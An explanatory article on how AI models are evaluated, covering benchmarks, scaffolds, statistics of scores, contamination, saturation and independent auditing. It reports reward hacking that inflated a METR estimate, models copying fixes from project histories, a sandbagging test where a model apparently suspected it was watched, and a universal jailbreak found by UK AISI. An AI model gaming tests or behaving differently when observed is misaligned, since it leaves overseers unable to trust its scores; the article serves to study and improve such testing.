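# Standardised, representative testing of AI models and the case for independent testers

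## What is an AI evaluation, and who carries it out?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI model, or of a product built on one. It measures what the model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. Developers use evaluations to decide whether a new model is ready for release, customers use them to choose between models, and governments use them to judge the risks of the technology. Most public debate is about general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long computer tasks on their own.

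Many evaluations use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Anyone can run several models on it and compare their results. Other evaluations have no fixed task list. In red teaming, experts probe a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. In an uplift study, researchers check whether people do better at a task with the model's help than with an ordinary tool such as a search engine.

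Testers have not agreed on a standard for any of this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that outsiders mostly test the most capable ("frontier") models under one-off confidential contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

### One test from start to finish

A tester who wants to know whether a new model could break into computer systems can't let it attack a real power grid, so they need a substitute task. A common one is the capture-the-flag challenge, borrowed from human hacking contests, in which the model has to find a short string of text, the flag, hidden inside a target computer. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's model-testing body, described its use of these challenges in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Its staff try to map how a skill could lead to harm before they choose the tasks. Testers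 are assuming that success at the challenge is evidence about the harm, and they have to check that assumption with experts in the field.

The prompt comes next, which is the written instruction that starts the model off. It stands in for a user, so it should read like something that user would write. If the worry is an attacker with little experience, the prompt should sound like a beginner's. The AI Security Institute suggests taking prompts directly from recorded conversations between such people and AI systems.

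On its own, a language model only turns text into more text, so it can't open a file or run a command. The tester puts a scaffold around it, which is software that gives the model tools, passes the results back, keeps track of a long job and helps it recover from errors. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses the word "harness" for much the same thing. It reports that GPT-5.5 scored better in the company's own hacking exercises when the scaffold used compaction, a way of preserving the important parts of a session as it grows longer.

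Much of the effort at this stage goes into elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance the model is capable of. Testers reword the prompt, adjust settings that control how varied the answers are, train the model a little further on similar tasks, or find ways around its safeguards. They have to do this tuning on a separate batch of tasks, because otherwise the final score would overstate the model's ability.

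The tester then decides how long the model may keep trying. This limit is usually set in tokens, which are fragments of text about the length of a short word. OpenAI cites a UK AISI exercise in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

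A flag hunt is easy to score because the model either produced the string or didn't. Multiple-choice questions are about as simple, since a program can compare the reply with an answer key. Open questions reveal more but are harder to mark. At UK AISI, subject experts write a rubric that sets out what a full or partial answer contains. A second AI model grades the answers using the rubric, and UK AISI checks its grades against human experts' marks. Even a correct flag needs checking, because models sometimes find it through a shortcut the designers didn't intend, such as opening a file that contains the answer. Testers call this reward hacking.

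The last step summarises all the attempts in one number. For a flag hunt, that is normally the share of challenges solved, compared with the results of human experts or earlier models. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, instead reports a "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which it predicts the model will succeed with a given reliability. Its test of GPT-5.4 shows how much the result depends on the earlier steps. METR's first estimate was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and when METR stopped counting those, the estimate dropped to about 6 hours. Such decisions are one reason that two testers can publish different scores for the same model.

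How long an evaluation takes depends on how thorough it is. In the tiered scheme that the AI Security Institute was piloting in its first year, automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. A worrying result would lead to manual work, and the most serious cases could take several weeks of expert red teaming. Launch dates leave little time for testing, so staff wrote up the method and a draft of the report before the model arrived.

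### Capability, tendency and safeguards

The flag hunt tests capability, meaning what a model can do if someone pushes it. A test of tendency examines what the model does when it has a choice. In one such test, summarised by OpenAI, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research put GPT-5.5 in a setting where it understood that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or make it unlearn what it knew. A model protecting itself would fail on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. GPT-5.5 answered correctly anyway. Apollo also read the model's reasoning traces, the intermediate working it produces before an answer. In 52% of these samples, it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison samples. GPT-5.5 may therefore have behaved well partly because it thought it was being watched. Researchers call this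 evaluation awareness, and it is a particular problem for tests of tendency.

In a safeguard test, the tester tries to get past the model's refusals and the filters around it, as an attacker would. UK AISI's experts tested GPT-5.5 this way and found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern of attack that got the model to produce forbidden hacking content across the malicious requests OpenAI supplied.

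What a score means depends on the kind of test that produced it. If a model refuses to look for the flag, a safeguard tester records a success, but a capability tester learns nothing about the model's skill. OpenAI's playbook gives separate advice for capability claims, safeguard claims and comparisons between models, and explicitly leaves claims about tendency unresolved.

A related distinction is between a bare model and a finished product, which is the model plus what the company adds to it, such as filters, monitoring, tools and standing instructions. Testers who want to know the worst a model could do ask for a version without the protections. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied both the final model and a "railfree" version, whose name suggests that the company had removed the guardrails. Testers who want to know what the public will use have to test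 and retest the product, because adding web search can change what it can do even when the underlying model stays the same.

### First-party and third-party testing

First-party testing is a developer's testing of its own models. Third-party testing is done by someone who is neither the developer nor its customer. The developer has full access but also a commercial interest in the results. Third-party testers are more credible, but they often don't have enough access to test thoroughly. Brundage and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have.

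The parties also differ somewhat on the role of outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety. Brundage and colleagues also want outsiders to be able to set their own criteria. UK AISI warned early on that the science was too immature for an independent test to certify a system as safe.

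### Testing a model, checking a company, judging a plan

Testing models is only one of the tasks an outsider can do, and people loosely call several of them "audits". The tasks other than testing start from a frontier AI framework, which is a developer's published plan for finding and limiting catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*.

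A company might promise in its framework that, before every release, staff will measure how much the model helps a novice who wants to make a biological weapon, and that a result above a stated threshold will trigger extra safeguards. Testing the model means measuring that help. A compliance audit checks whether staff ran the test before the release and added the safeguards if the result crossed the threshold. An adequacy assessment examines whether the promise itself is good enough, because a company can follow a bad plan exactly and pass its compliance audit every year. For example, the threshold may be too high, or a patient attacker may be able to get round the safeguards.

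These jobs call for different people and different evidence. Homewood and colleagues suggest that accounting firms, law firms and evaluation groups such as METR could do compliance work, which would involve reading internal reports and interviewing staff as well as examining technical systems. They reserve the word "audit" for checks against legal duties and call a voluntary check a "review". Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" much more broadly, to cover both verifying a company's claims and evaluating its systems and practices against outside standards. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, excludes auditing and regulatory compliance from its guidance on third-party assessments. Because usage varies, the claim that a company "has passed an audit" is unclear unless it specifies what the auditor examined.

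The law also provides for compliance audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an outside auditor will have to report whether a large developer has substantially complied with the Act's requirements, one of which is that it follow its own framework. The developer defines the risk thresholds in that framework. METR (2026) came closer to an adequacy assessment in May 2026, when it reviewed one section of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. METR's reviewers assessed the section's argument about catastrophic risk from models automating research and development. They published an original and an updated review, and said they expected Anthropic to revise the report along the lines that the update anticipated.

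### The main actors

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta test their own models and largely decide which outsiders can examine them more closely, and when. In the United States, the federal tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Its British counterpart, UK AISI, tests models before and after release and publishes Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations. According to Brundage and colleagues, pre-release testing by the two government bodies has found safety problems that developers then fixed.

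Among private testers, METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research (2024) describes its focus as "deceptively aligned" AI, meaning models that appear to share their developers' aims while pursuing others. University groups and independent benchmark makers write many of the public test sets that other testers use. Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, for example, runs AI agents through a collection of them.

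### From academic benchmarks to audit laws

Researchers first used benchmarks to compare methods. The ImageNet contest, which ran every year from 2010 to 2017, ranked image-recognition programs on a shared set of photographs. Language researchers followed with GLUE in 2018 and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, in 2020. When chatbots arrived, testers mostly continued to ask questions and mark the answers. They added the scaffolds and token budgets described above as models began to work through long tasks with tools.

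Governments entered the field in 2023. Britain's institute dates its work from November of that year, the month of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Apollo Research, then about six months old, prepared a demonstration for the summit that a language model under pressure can deceive its user. The United States also set up an institute, and the two agreed to cooperate and began work on joint testing. At a second summit, in Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the European Union recognised that governments had a role in setting risk thresholds. The British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025.

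Outside checks on the companies themselves came later. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing, under their strict definition, did not yet exist. They did count METR's earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. California and New York had already imposed transparency and safety duties on large developers when the governor of Illinois signed an AI safety law on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require a yearly independent audit, as the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

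That duty begins only in January 2028, but developers have already started to give outsiders access by agreement. In October 2026 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, and two others that study how models work and behave, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's part, in which six people spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them.

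## Why do testers get different scores for the same model?

A benchmark fixes the questions and the scoring rule, but the tester chooses the prompt, the scaffold, the budget, the grader and the version of the model, and two testers rarely make the same choices. GPQA-Diamond is one of the simplest benchmarks, with 198 science questions and four possible answers to each. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four public programs for running it, and each gives the model a different instruction. The default temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, ranges from 0 to 1 across the four programs.

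Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks independently of developers, tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with published weights. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. But scores varied about as much when Epoch AI kept the set-up the same, so the spread may be due to chance alone. The test has only 198 questions, so a score of 77% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way.

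### How far chance can move a score

Suppose one model answers 70% of 500 questions correctly and another answers 74%. The questions are a sample of those the benchmark could have included, and a different sample would have produced somewhat different scores. The standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 2 points for each model here. If each model had its own 500 questions, the two results are independent, and the standard error of the difference is √(2.05² + 1.96²), or 2.84 points. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 5.6 points. The 4-point lead is smaller than the margin, so the test hasn't shown that the second model is better.

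In most tests, though, both models answer the same questions, so the tester can compare them question by question. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores and leaves the difference nearly unchanged. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. Suppose there are 60 of these among the 500 questions, with the stronger model right on 40 and the weaker on 20. The standard error is now √((d − δ²)/n), where d is the share of questions on which the models differ (0.12) and δ is the lead (0.04). The margin of error shrinks to 3.0 points, which makes the 4-point lead statistically significant. If the two models' answers were independent, they would differ on about 202 questions, and the margin of error would be the original 5.6 points.

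Clustering, by contrast, widens the margin of error. Benchmarks often include several questions about one passage or one piece of software, and a model that misreads the passage will probably get most of them wrong. Five such questions carry less information than five unrelated ones. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With 100 groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the variance triples and the margin grows by a factor of √3, from 5.6 points to 9.6. If the question-by-question differences are equally correlated, the paired margin grows from 3.0 points to 5.2, and the 4-point lead again falls within it.

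### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

Some of the best evidence on how individual settings affect scores comes from government institutes. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the third joint test by a network of these institutes, with participants from the European Commission and eight countries, including Britain, Singapore, France and Canada. The aim was to study testing methods more than the models. In the cybersecurity half, which UK AISI led, the testers ran two open models, "E" and "F", on two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, Cybench (40 professional-level tasks) and Intercode (79 easier ones). Each model had ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and tools for running Python and operating-system commands. The testers then changed one setting at a time.

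Extra instructions to reason step by step didn't help. On Intercode, Model E's success rate fell from 67.5% to 62.0% with one version of the instructions and 62.8% with another. Model F's fell from 56.5% to 55.6% and 50.8%. The testers fitted a statistical model to all the runs and found no significant effect from the prompt.

Removing a tool also lowered success rates only slightly. The models often found a workaround, such as running Python from the command line after the testers removed the Python tool, but these workarounds used far more tokens. Without the Python tool, token use on Intercode rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F, so a token limit that was generous with the tool could be tight without it.

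Model E's average Intercode score fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while Model F's changed little. The testers suspected that Model F's other settings, which already excluded unlikely words, had limited the effect of temperature.

Some of the variation came from faults in the tests. The prompt for one Intercode challenge referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of it. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The models could still have solved these tasks in other ways, so nobody knows how much the faults lowered their scores. They may well have lowered one model's score more than the other's.

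The exercise covered only two open models and two alternative prompts, so it can't show that prompts and tools are generally unimportant. Replacing the whole scaffold, which changes the prompt, the tools and the handling of errors together, has a larger effect. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold alone made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model.

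Developers' own scores on SWE-bench Verified are hard to compare for similar reasons. According to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, Anthropic turned the model's reasoning off for Claude 4 and on again for Opus 4.6, and has averaged its results over 5 trials, then 25, then 5 again. OpenAI used only 477 of the 500 problems. If a model solved 350 of those and would have failed the 23 omitted problems, it would score 73% on OpenAI's subset and 70% on the full set.

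When Epoch AI ran GPQA on models released between 2023 and 2025, most of its scores closely matched the developers', so differences between testers don't mean that developers' figures are generally inflated. But GPQA is a multiple-choice test, which leaves a tester far fewer decisions to make than a long programming task does.

### Token budgets and repeated attempts

A larger token budget doesn't always raise a model's score. UK AISI saw gains from a tenfold larger budget, but in the joint exercise, doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, and returns had begun to diminish before 1 million. Model E hit the limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench runs, but a larger budget mostly led to more repetition. It repeated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next at some point in 55% of all its samples. Model F usually gave up long before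 the limit. Seah and colleagues caution that more capable models might benefit from a larger budget.

The number of attempts can change a score even more, because testers don't agree on what counts as a success. If a model succeeds on 30% of its attempts, the chance that it fails five independent attempts in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so it has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. One tester can report 30% and another 83%, and both can be correct. The higher figure is relevant to an attacker who can see whether an attempt worked and can cheaply try again, and the lower one to a customer who needs the right answer the first time. If success means getting all five attempts right, the score is about 0.2%. OpenAI suggests that testers also consider the expected cost of each success, which for this model would be the cost of about 3.3 attempts.

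The 83% figure is correct only if the model has the same 30% chance on every task. A model could also average 30% by always solving three tasks in ten and never solving the rest, in which case extra attempts would not raise its score. Real models seem to be somewhere in between. On Intercode, Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 45 of the 79 tasks, and Model E did so for 39. A tester therefore can't work out the five-attempt score from the average and has to run the attempts.

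Repeating a test also makes the average score steadier, up to a point. In the joint exercise, the uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Repeated runs reduce the effect of randomness in a model's answers, but not the uncertainty that comes from using a small set of questions.

### Graders and refusals

The other half of the joint exercise, which Singapore led, tested whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Human annotators and two other AI models acting as judges marked every run as a pass or a fail. Depending on the language, one AI judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%.

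The judges were usually more lenient than the human annotators. They classed a task as harmless even though it instructed an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one. In other cases, an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. The humans failed it for partly complying, while some judges passed it because it hadn't finished. The human marks weren't a perfect standard either, since annotators disagreed about borderline cases, such as whether an agent may send a doctor personal data without anonymising it. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) have since run a joint evaluation of data leaks during routine use, partly because of such inconsistencies in grading.

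Refusals are hard to grade. In this exercise, a refusal counted as a pass on malicious tasks and a fail on harmless ones, and the French team found a single pass rate across both kinds of task extremely hard to interpret. Refusals also lower capability scores, so OpenAI asks testers to report how many samples refusals affected.

A model can also look safe because it is weak. On leaks of sensitive information, one agent scored 8 points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team thought the agent was simply worse at following an attacker's instructions in Farsi, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved.

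### The same name, a different system

Most benchmark scores come from an API, the interface through which software calls a model, while most people use a website or an app. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared scores from the two for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Between March and May 2026, they sent each chatbot and its closest API equivalent the same questions from nine benchmarks, within seconds of each other, and repeated every question five times. They switched off memory and, where they could, web search.

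Systems scored 3.4 points higher on average through the API than through the chatbot, and the difference remained significant after allowing for clustering. For GPT-5.4 Thinking the gap was 4.6 points, about the same as the average difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 when both ran through the API. The order of the systems also changed, mainly where their scores were close together. On MMLU, where all seven scored between about 92% and 96%, the correlation between the API and chatbot rankings was only 0.11. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, it was 0.96.

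The researchers then tried to reproduce the chatbots' behaviour through the API. They added publicly circulated versions of the companies' hidden standing instructions and, for some models, varied the temperature and the amount of reasoning, but the accuracy gap barely changed. They couldn't confirm that each company serves exactly the same model in its chatbot and through its API, so part of the gap may come from differences between the models.

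The gap can be much wider for behaviour that safeguards are meant to shape. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) found that ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times more often in the chat interface than through the API. With ChatGPT-5 the differences were much smaller, and behaviour was slightly worse in the chat interface. Because the gap varies by model, a tester can't correct for the interface by adding a fixed number of points.

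Scores for open models also depend on the host, because many companies host these models and some do it badly. Epoch AI found hosts that cut answers short or returned empty ones. With one host, the reasoning setting never reached gpt-oss, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Hosts made more errors with newer models, which testers are in the greatest hurry to score.

### A test of seven chatbots on voting

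A dispute before the November 2026 US midterm elections involved several of these choices. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI platforms with questions that voters commonly type into Google. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported that 13.9% of October's answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

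Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface, NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web. Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, given what Wang and Kirgis found, but the web results count against it, and an average gap of 3.4 points is far too small to explain the difference between one answer in three and one in ten. Wang and colleagues did find larger gaps, up to 28 points for a small Claude model on a test of flattery, so the web results are the better evidence about what voters saw.

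The products were also changing. OpenAI announced in an October 20 update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT now included voting information from Democracy Works, which compiles it with state and local officials. Answers from the start and end of that month may have come from rather different products.

Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in May the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. The nonprofit's figure for clear factual errors, across all its election questions, was 5.1%. The two groups asked different questions of different sets of chatbots, five months apart, and graded the answers by their own rules, so nobody can tell from the two percentages whether chatbots improved over the summer.

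### The case against fixing everything

If every tester used the same prompt, scaffold, temperature and budget, scores would be easier to compare, but some models would be at a disadvantage. Had the institutes fixed the temperature at 1.15, they would have badly underrated Model E but hardly changed Model F's score. Seah and colleagues instead recommend a quick trial on a few tasks to find good settings for each model before the full test.

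Scaffolds pose the same problem on a larger scale. Epoch AI thinks a shared scaffold is usually good enough for comparing models, but that measuring the limits of what AI can do requires leading products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. However, a tester who keeps adjusting the scaffold for each model may end up tuning it to the benchmark. Tailoring also takes time, and the AI Security Institute treated how much effort to spend on each model as an open question, since uneven effort makes results harder to compare.

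OpenAI accepts both approaches as long as the tester says which one they used. For comparisons, it recommends a shared scaffold or a small set of scaffolds chosen in advance, and suggests its own programming agent, Codex, as one option. Codex is open source, so anyone can inspect it, but competitors' models may not perform at their best in a scaffold that OpenAI built.

A buyer choosing between two models can reasonably rely on the fixed set-up, but a government that wants to know whether a determined attacker could misuse a model needs the strongest performance testers can get, even if no other model has been tested the same way. A fixed set-up also doesn't stay suitable for long, because models and scaffolds improve. When METR expanded its tasks and moved to new testing software, it re-tested models under the new arrangement. Without those re-tests, nobody could have distinguished progress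 in the models from a change in the measurement.

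## Do benchmarks measure what they claim to measure?

Suppose a developer tests a model's reasoning with 200 logic puzzles from a popular website, and the model solves 180 of them. It may have worked out the answers, or it may have memorised them during training. The score is 90% in both cases. A tester could check which happened by changing the names and numbers in each puzzle, because a model that can reason should do about as well on the altered versions.

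Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence and extroversion. Reducing a test's margin of error doesn't improve its construct validity. For example, a puzzle test may measure recall instead of the intended skill, and adding puzzles or repeating runs would only make that measurement more precise.

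The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) gives the example of a simple puzzle that the model has to answer in a complicated format. A model that solves the puzzle but gets the format wrong looks worse at logic than it is. Medical exams can make a model look better than it is, because people may take its high score as proof of a doctor's expertise when the exams cover only a small part of what doctors do.

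### The review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the Oxford Internet Institute, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks to find out how common such problems are. The researchers started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. The AI model GPT-4o mini then screened the titles and abstracts and excluded papers that weren't mainly about a new benchmark, which left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers checked those by hand and kept 445. In a check on 50 papers, the AI screening had wrongly excluded one of the nine that belonged in the review.

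For each paper, the reviewers recorded what the authors wanted to measure, whether they defined it, and whether the definition is widely agreed. They also recorded where the tasks came from, how the authors selected them, and how closely they resembled real use. Finally, the reviewers recorded how the authors scored answers and compared models, and whether they gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

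Most papers (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of the definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Some papers (12.3%) relied entirely on convenience sampling, meaning they took all their tasks from datasets that were easy to get, and another 27.0% did so for some of their tasks. Only 17.1% used any random sampling. To compare models, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, and 53.4% of papers presented evidence of validity.

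Convenience sampling causes trouble because the people who made the original dataset had a different purpose. AIME, an American maths contest, bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how well it does arithmetic with large numbers, which is hard for language models.

Some of the review's figures are less reliable than they look. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers. They agreed on whether a paper defined its target 54% of the time, when chance would have produced 50%. That is a score of 0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They scored 0.12 on the sampling method and averaged 0.52 over all 30 questions. Bean, Hafner and colleagues later wrote in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* that about half of the papers lacked a clear definition, which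 fits the 78.2% only if they counted contested definitions as unclear. The review may also have missed benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some that developers quote when they launch models.

The researchers make eight recommendations and try them out on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that they consider generally valid.

| Recommendation | How GSM8K compares |
|---|---|
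| Define the quality being measured and score its parts separately | The authors define the target clearly but don't separate reading comprehension from logic |
| Measure only that quality | Arithmetic slips can spoil good reasoning; the authors gave their own model a calculator but didn't build one into the test |
| Choose tasks that represent the whole range | The writers worked from varied prompts, but the set has no reworded versions of its questions |
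| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | The authors had the problems written from scratch |
| Prepare for contamination | The set has no hidden questions, and models did significantly worse on new problems of the same kind |
| Use statistics to compare models | The authors report several runs with standard deviations |
| Analyse the errors | The authors didn't, but later researchers did and used the results to improve models |
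| Justify the benchmark's validity | The authors explain how it differs from older maths sets, but not how school maths relates to reasoning in general |

### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, looked more valid than most benchmarks because its tasks come from real software projects. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses problem reports that programmers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own fix. A program then runs tests that the model can't see. Some failed on the old code and should pass if the problem is fixed. Others already passed and should still pass if the change broke nothing else. The model gets credit only if every test passes, though that doesn't mean the project's maintainers would accept its code.

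Some of SWE-bench's tests rejected correct fixes, and some of its issue reports were too vague to act on. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and released 500 that passed the review as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on it became a standard part of model launches.

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description didn't specify. One required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed.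 In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. For example, one description covered a single bug while the tests covered three. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems in the audit, and comes to about 82 of the full 500 problems. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6%, so the best models had little room left to improve by writing better code.

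Models nevertheless passed some of the faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning trace contained information about the parameter from the project's later history. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) over 15 turns per problem, and used another model to check that the prompts hadn't revealed too much. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the problem's identification code.

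OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. In February 2026 it stopped reporting the scores and recommended that other developers switch to the newer SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI has a commercial interest in which benchmarks people use, but it published examples that anyone can check, and its own model was among the contaminated ones.

On the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the replacement, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. A separate audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

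Models scored above 70% even though about 30% of the tasks were broken, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. Some had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. Human reviewers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Models may also have known or guessed the hidden requirements. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

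### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that it can't be used to rank them. This can happen without any leak or cheating, and on a valid benchmark it means that models have mastered the task.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by its standard error to get a ratio, R. Their saturation index, exp(−R²), approaches 1 as the leading models become indistinguishable. It was at least 0.7, which they class as high, on 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

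That count depends heavily on how they calculated the standard error. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, they treated a benchmark with n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 80% on 500 questions and the fifth-best scores 77%. With all 500 questions, the standard error of the gap is 2.6 points and the index is 0.26, which is low. With √500 (about 22) questions, the standard error is 12.3 points and the index is 0.94, which is in the highest class. When the researchers repeated their analysis with the full number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in a similar order, but only 18.3% stayed in the same class. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are most saturated than about how many are saturated.

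Faulty questions lower the highest score a model can earn by answering correctly. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU contain errors. The seven systems in the chatbot comparison described earlier missed only about 4% to 8% of MMLU questions, so much of the remaining difference between their scores may come from how they answer the faulty ones.

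### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. Unlike saturation, it can affect one model and not another, so a weaker model can outscore a stronger one even when both are well below the maximum score.

Developers can contaminate a model accidentally, because they train on huge amounts of public text that includes benchmarks and discussion of them, and filtering out all of that material is hard. Bean and colleagues also describe a slower process with a similar effect. Researchers keep the techniques that raise scores on a popular benchmark, so the techniques come to suit that benchmark in particular, even if no model has seen its questions.

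A model that recites an answer has clearly been exposed to it, but a tester can't tell from this how many points the exposure added to the model's score. To estimate that, the tester needs new questions of the same kind and difficulty, like the ones that revealed the drop in scores on GSM8K.

### Selective submission to leaderboards

A developer can also get a misleading score by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. The main evidence comes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), a website where users type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

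Each rating depends partly on luck, such as which users happened to vote. The highest of several ratings is therefore too high on average, even if the versions are identical:

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂ₙ)] > E[β̂ₖ]

Here β̂ₖ is the measured rating of version k. If chance errors in the ratings have a standard deviation of about 10 points, the highest rating among 10 identical versions will be about 15 points too high on average, and the highest among 27 about 20 points too high.

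Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private model versions on Chatbot Arena in the month before it released Llama 4. To see how much a company could gain from such testing, the researchers entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which makes these models and competes on the leaderboard.

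Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who publishes only the best result benefits from that noise. Arena's better argument concerns the size of the gain, which it put at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new users vote on the released model. It also said that any developer could test privately, although Singh and colleagues saw no private models from academic labs.

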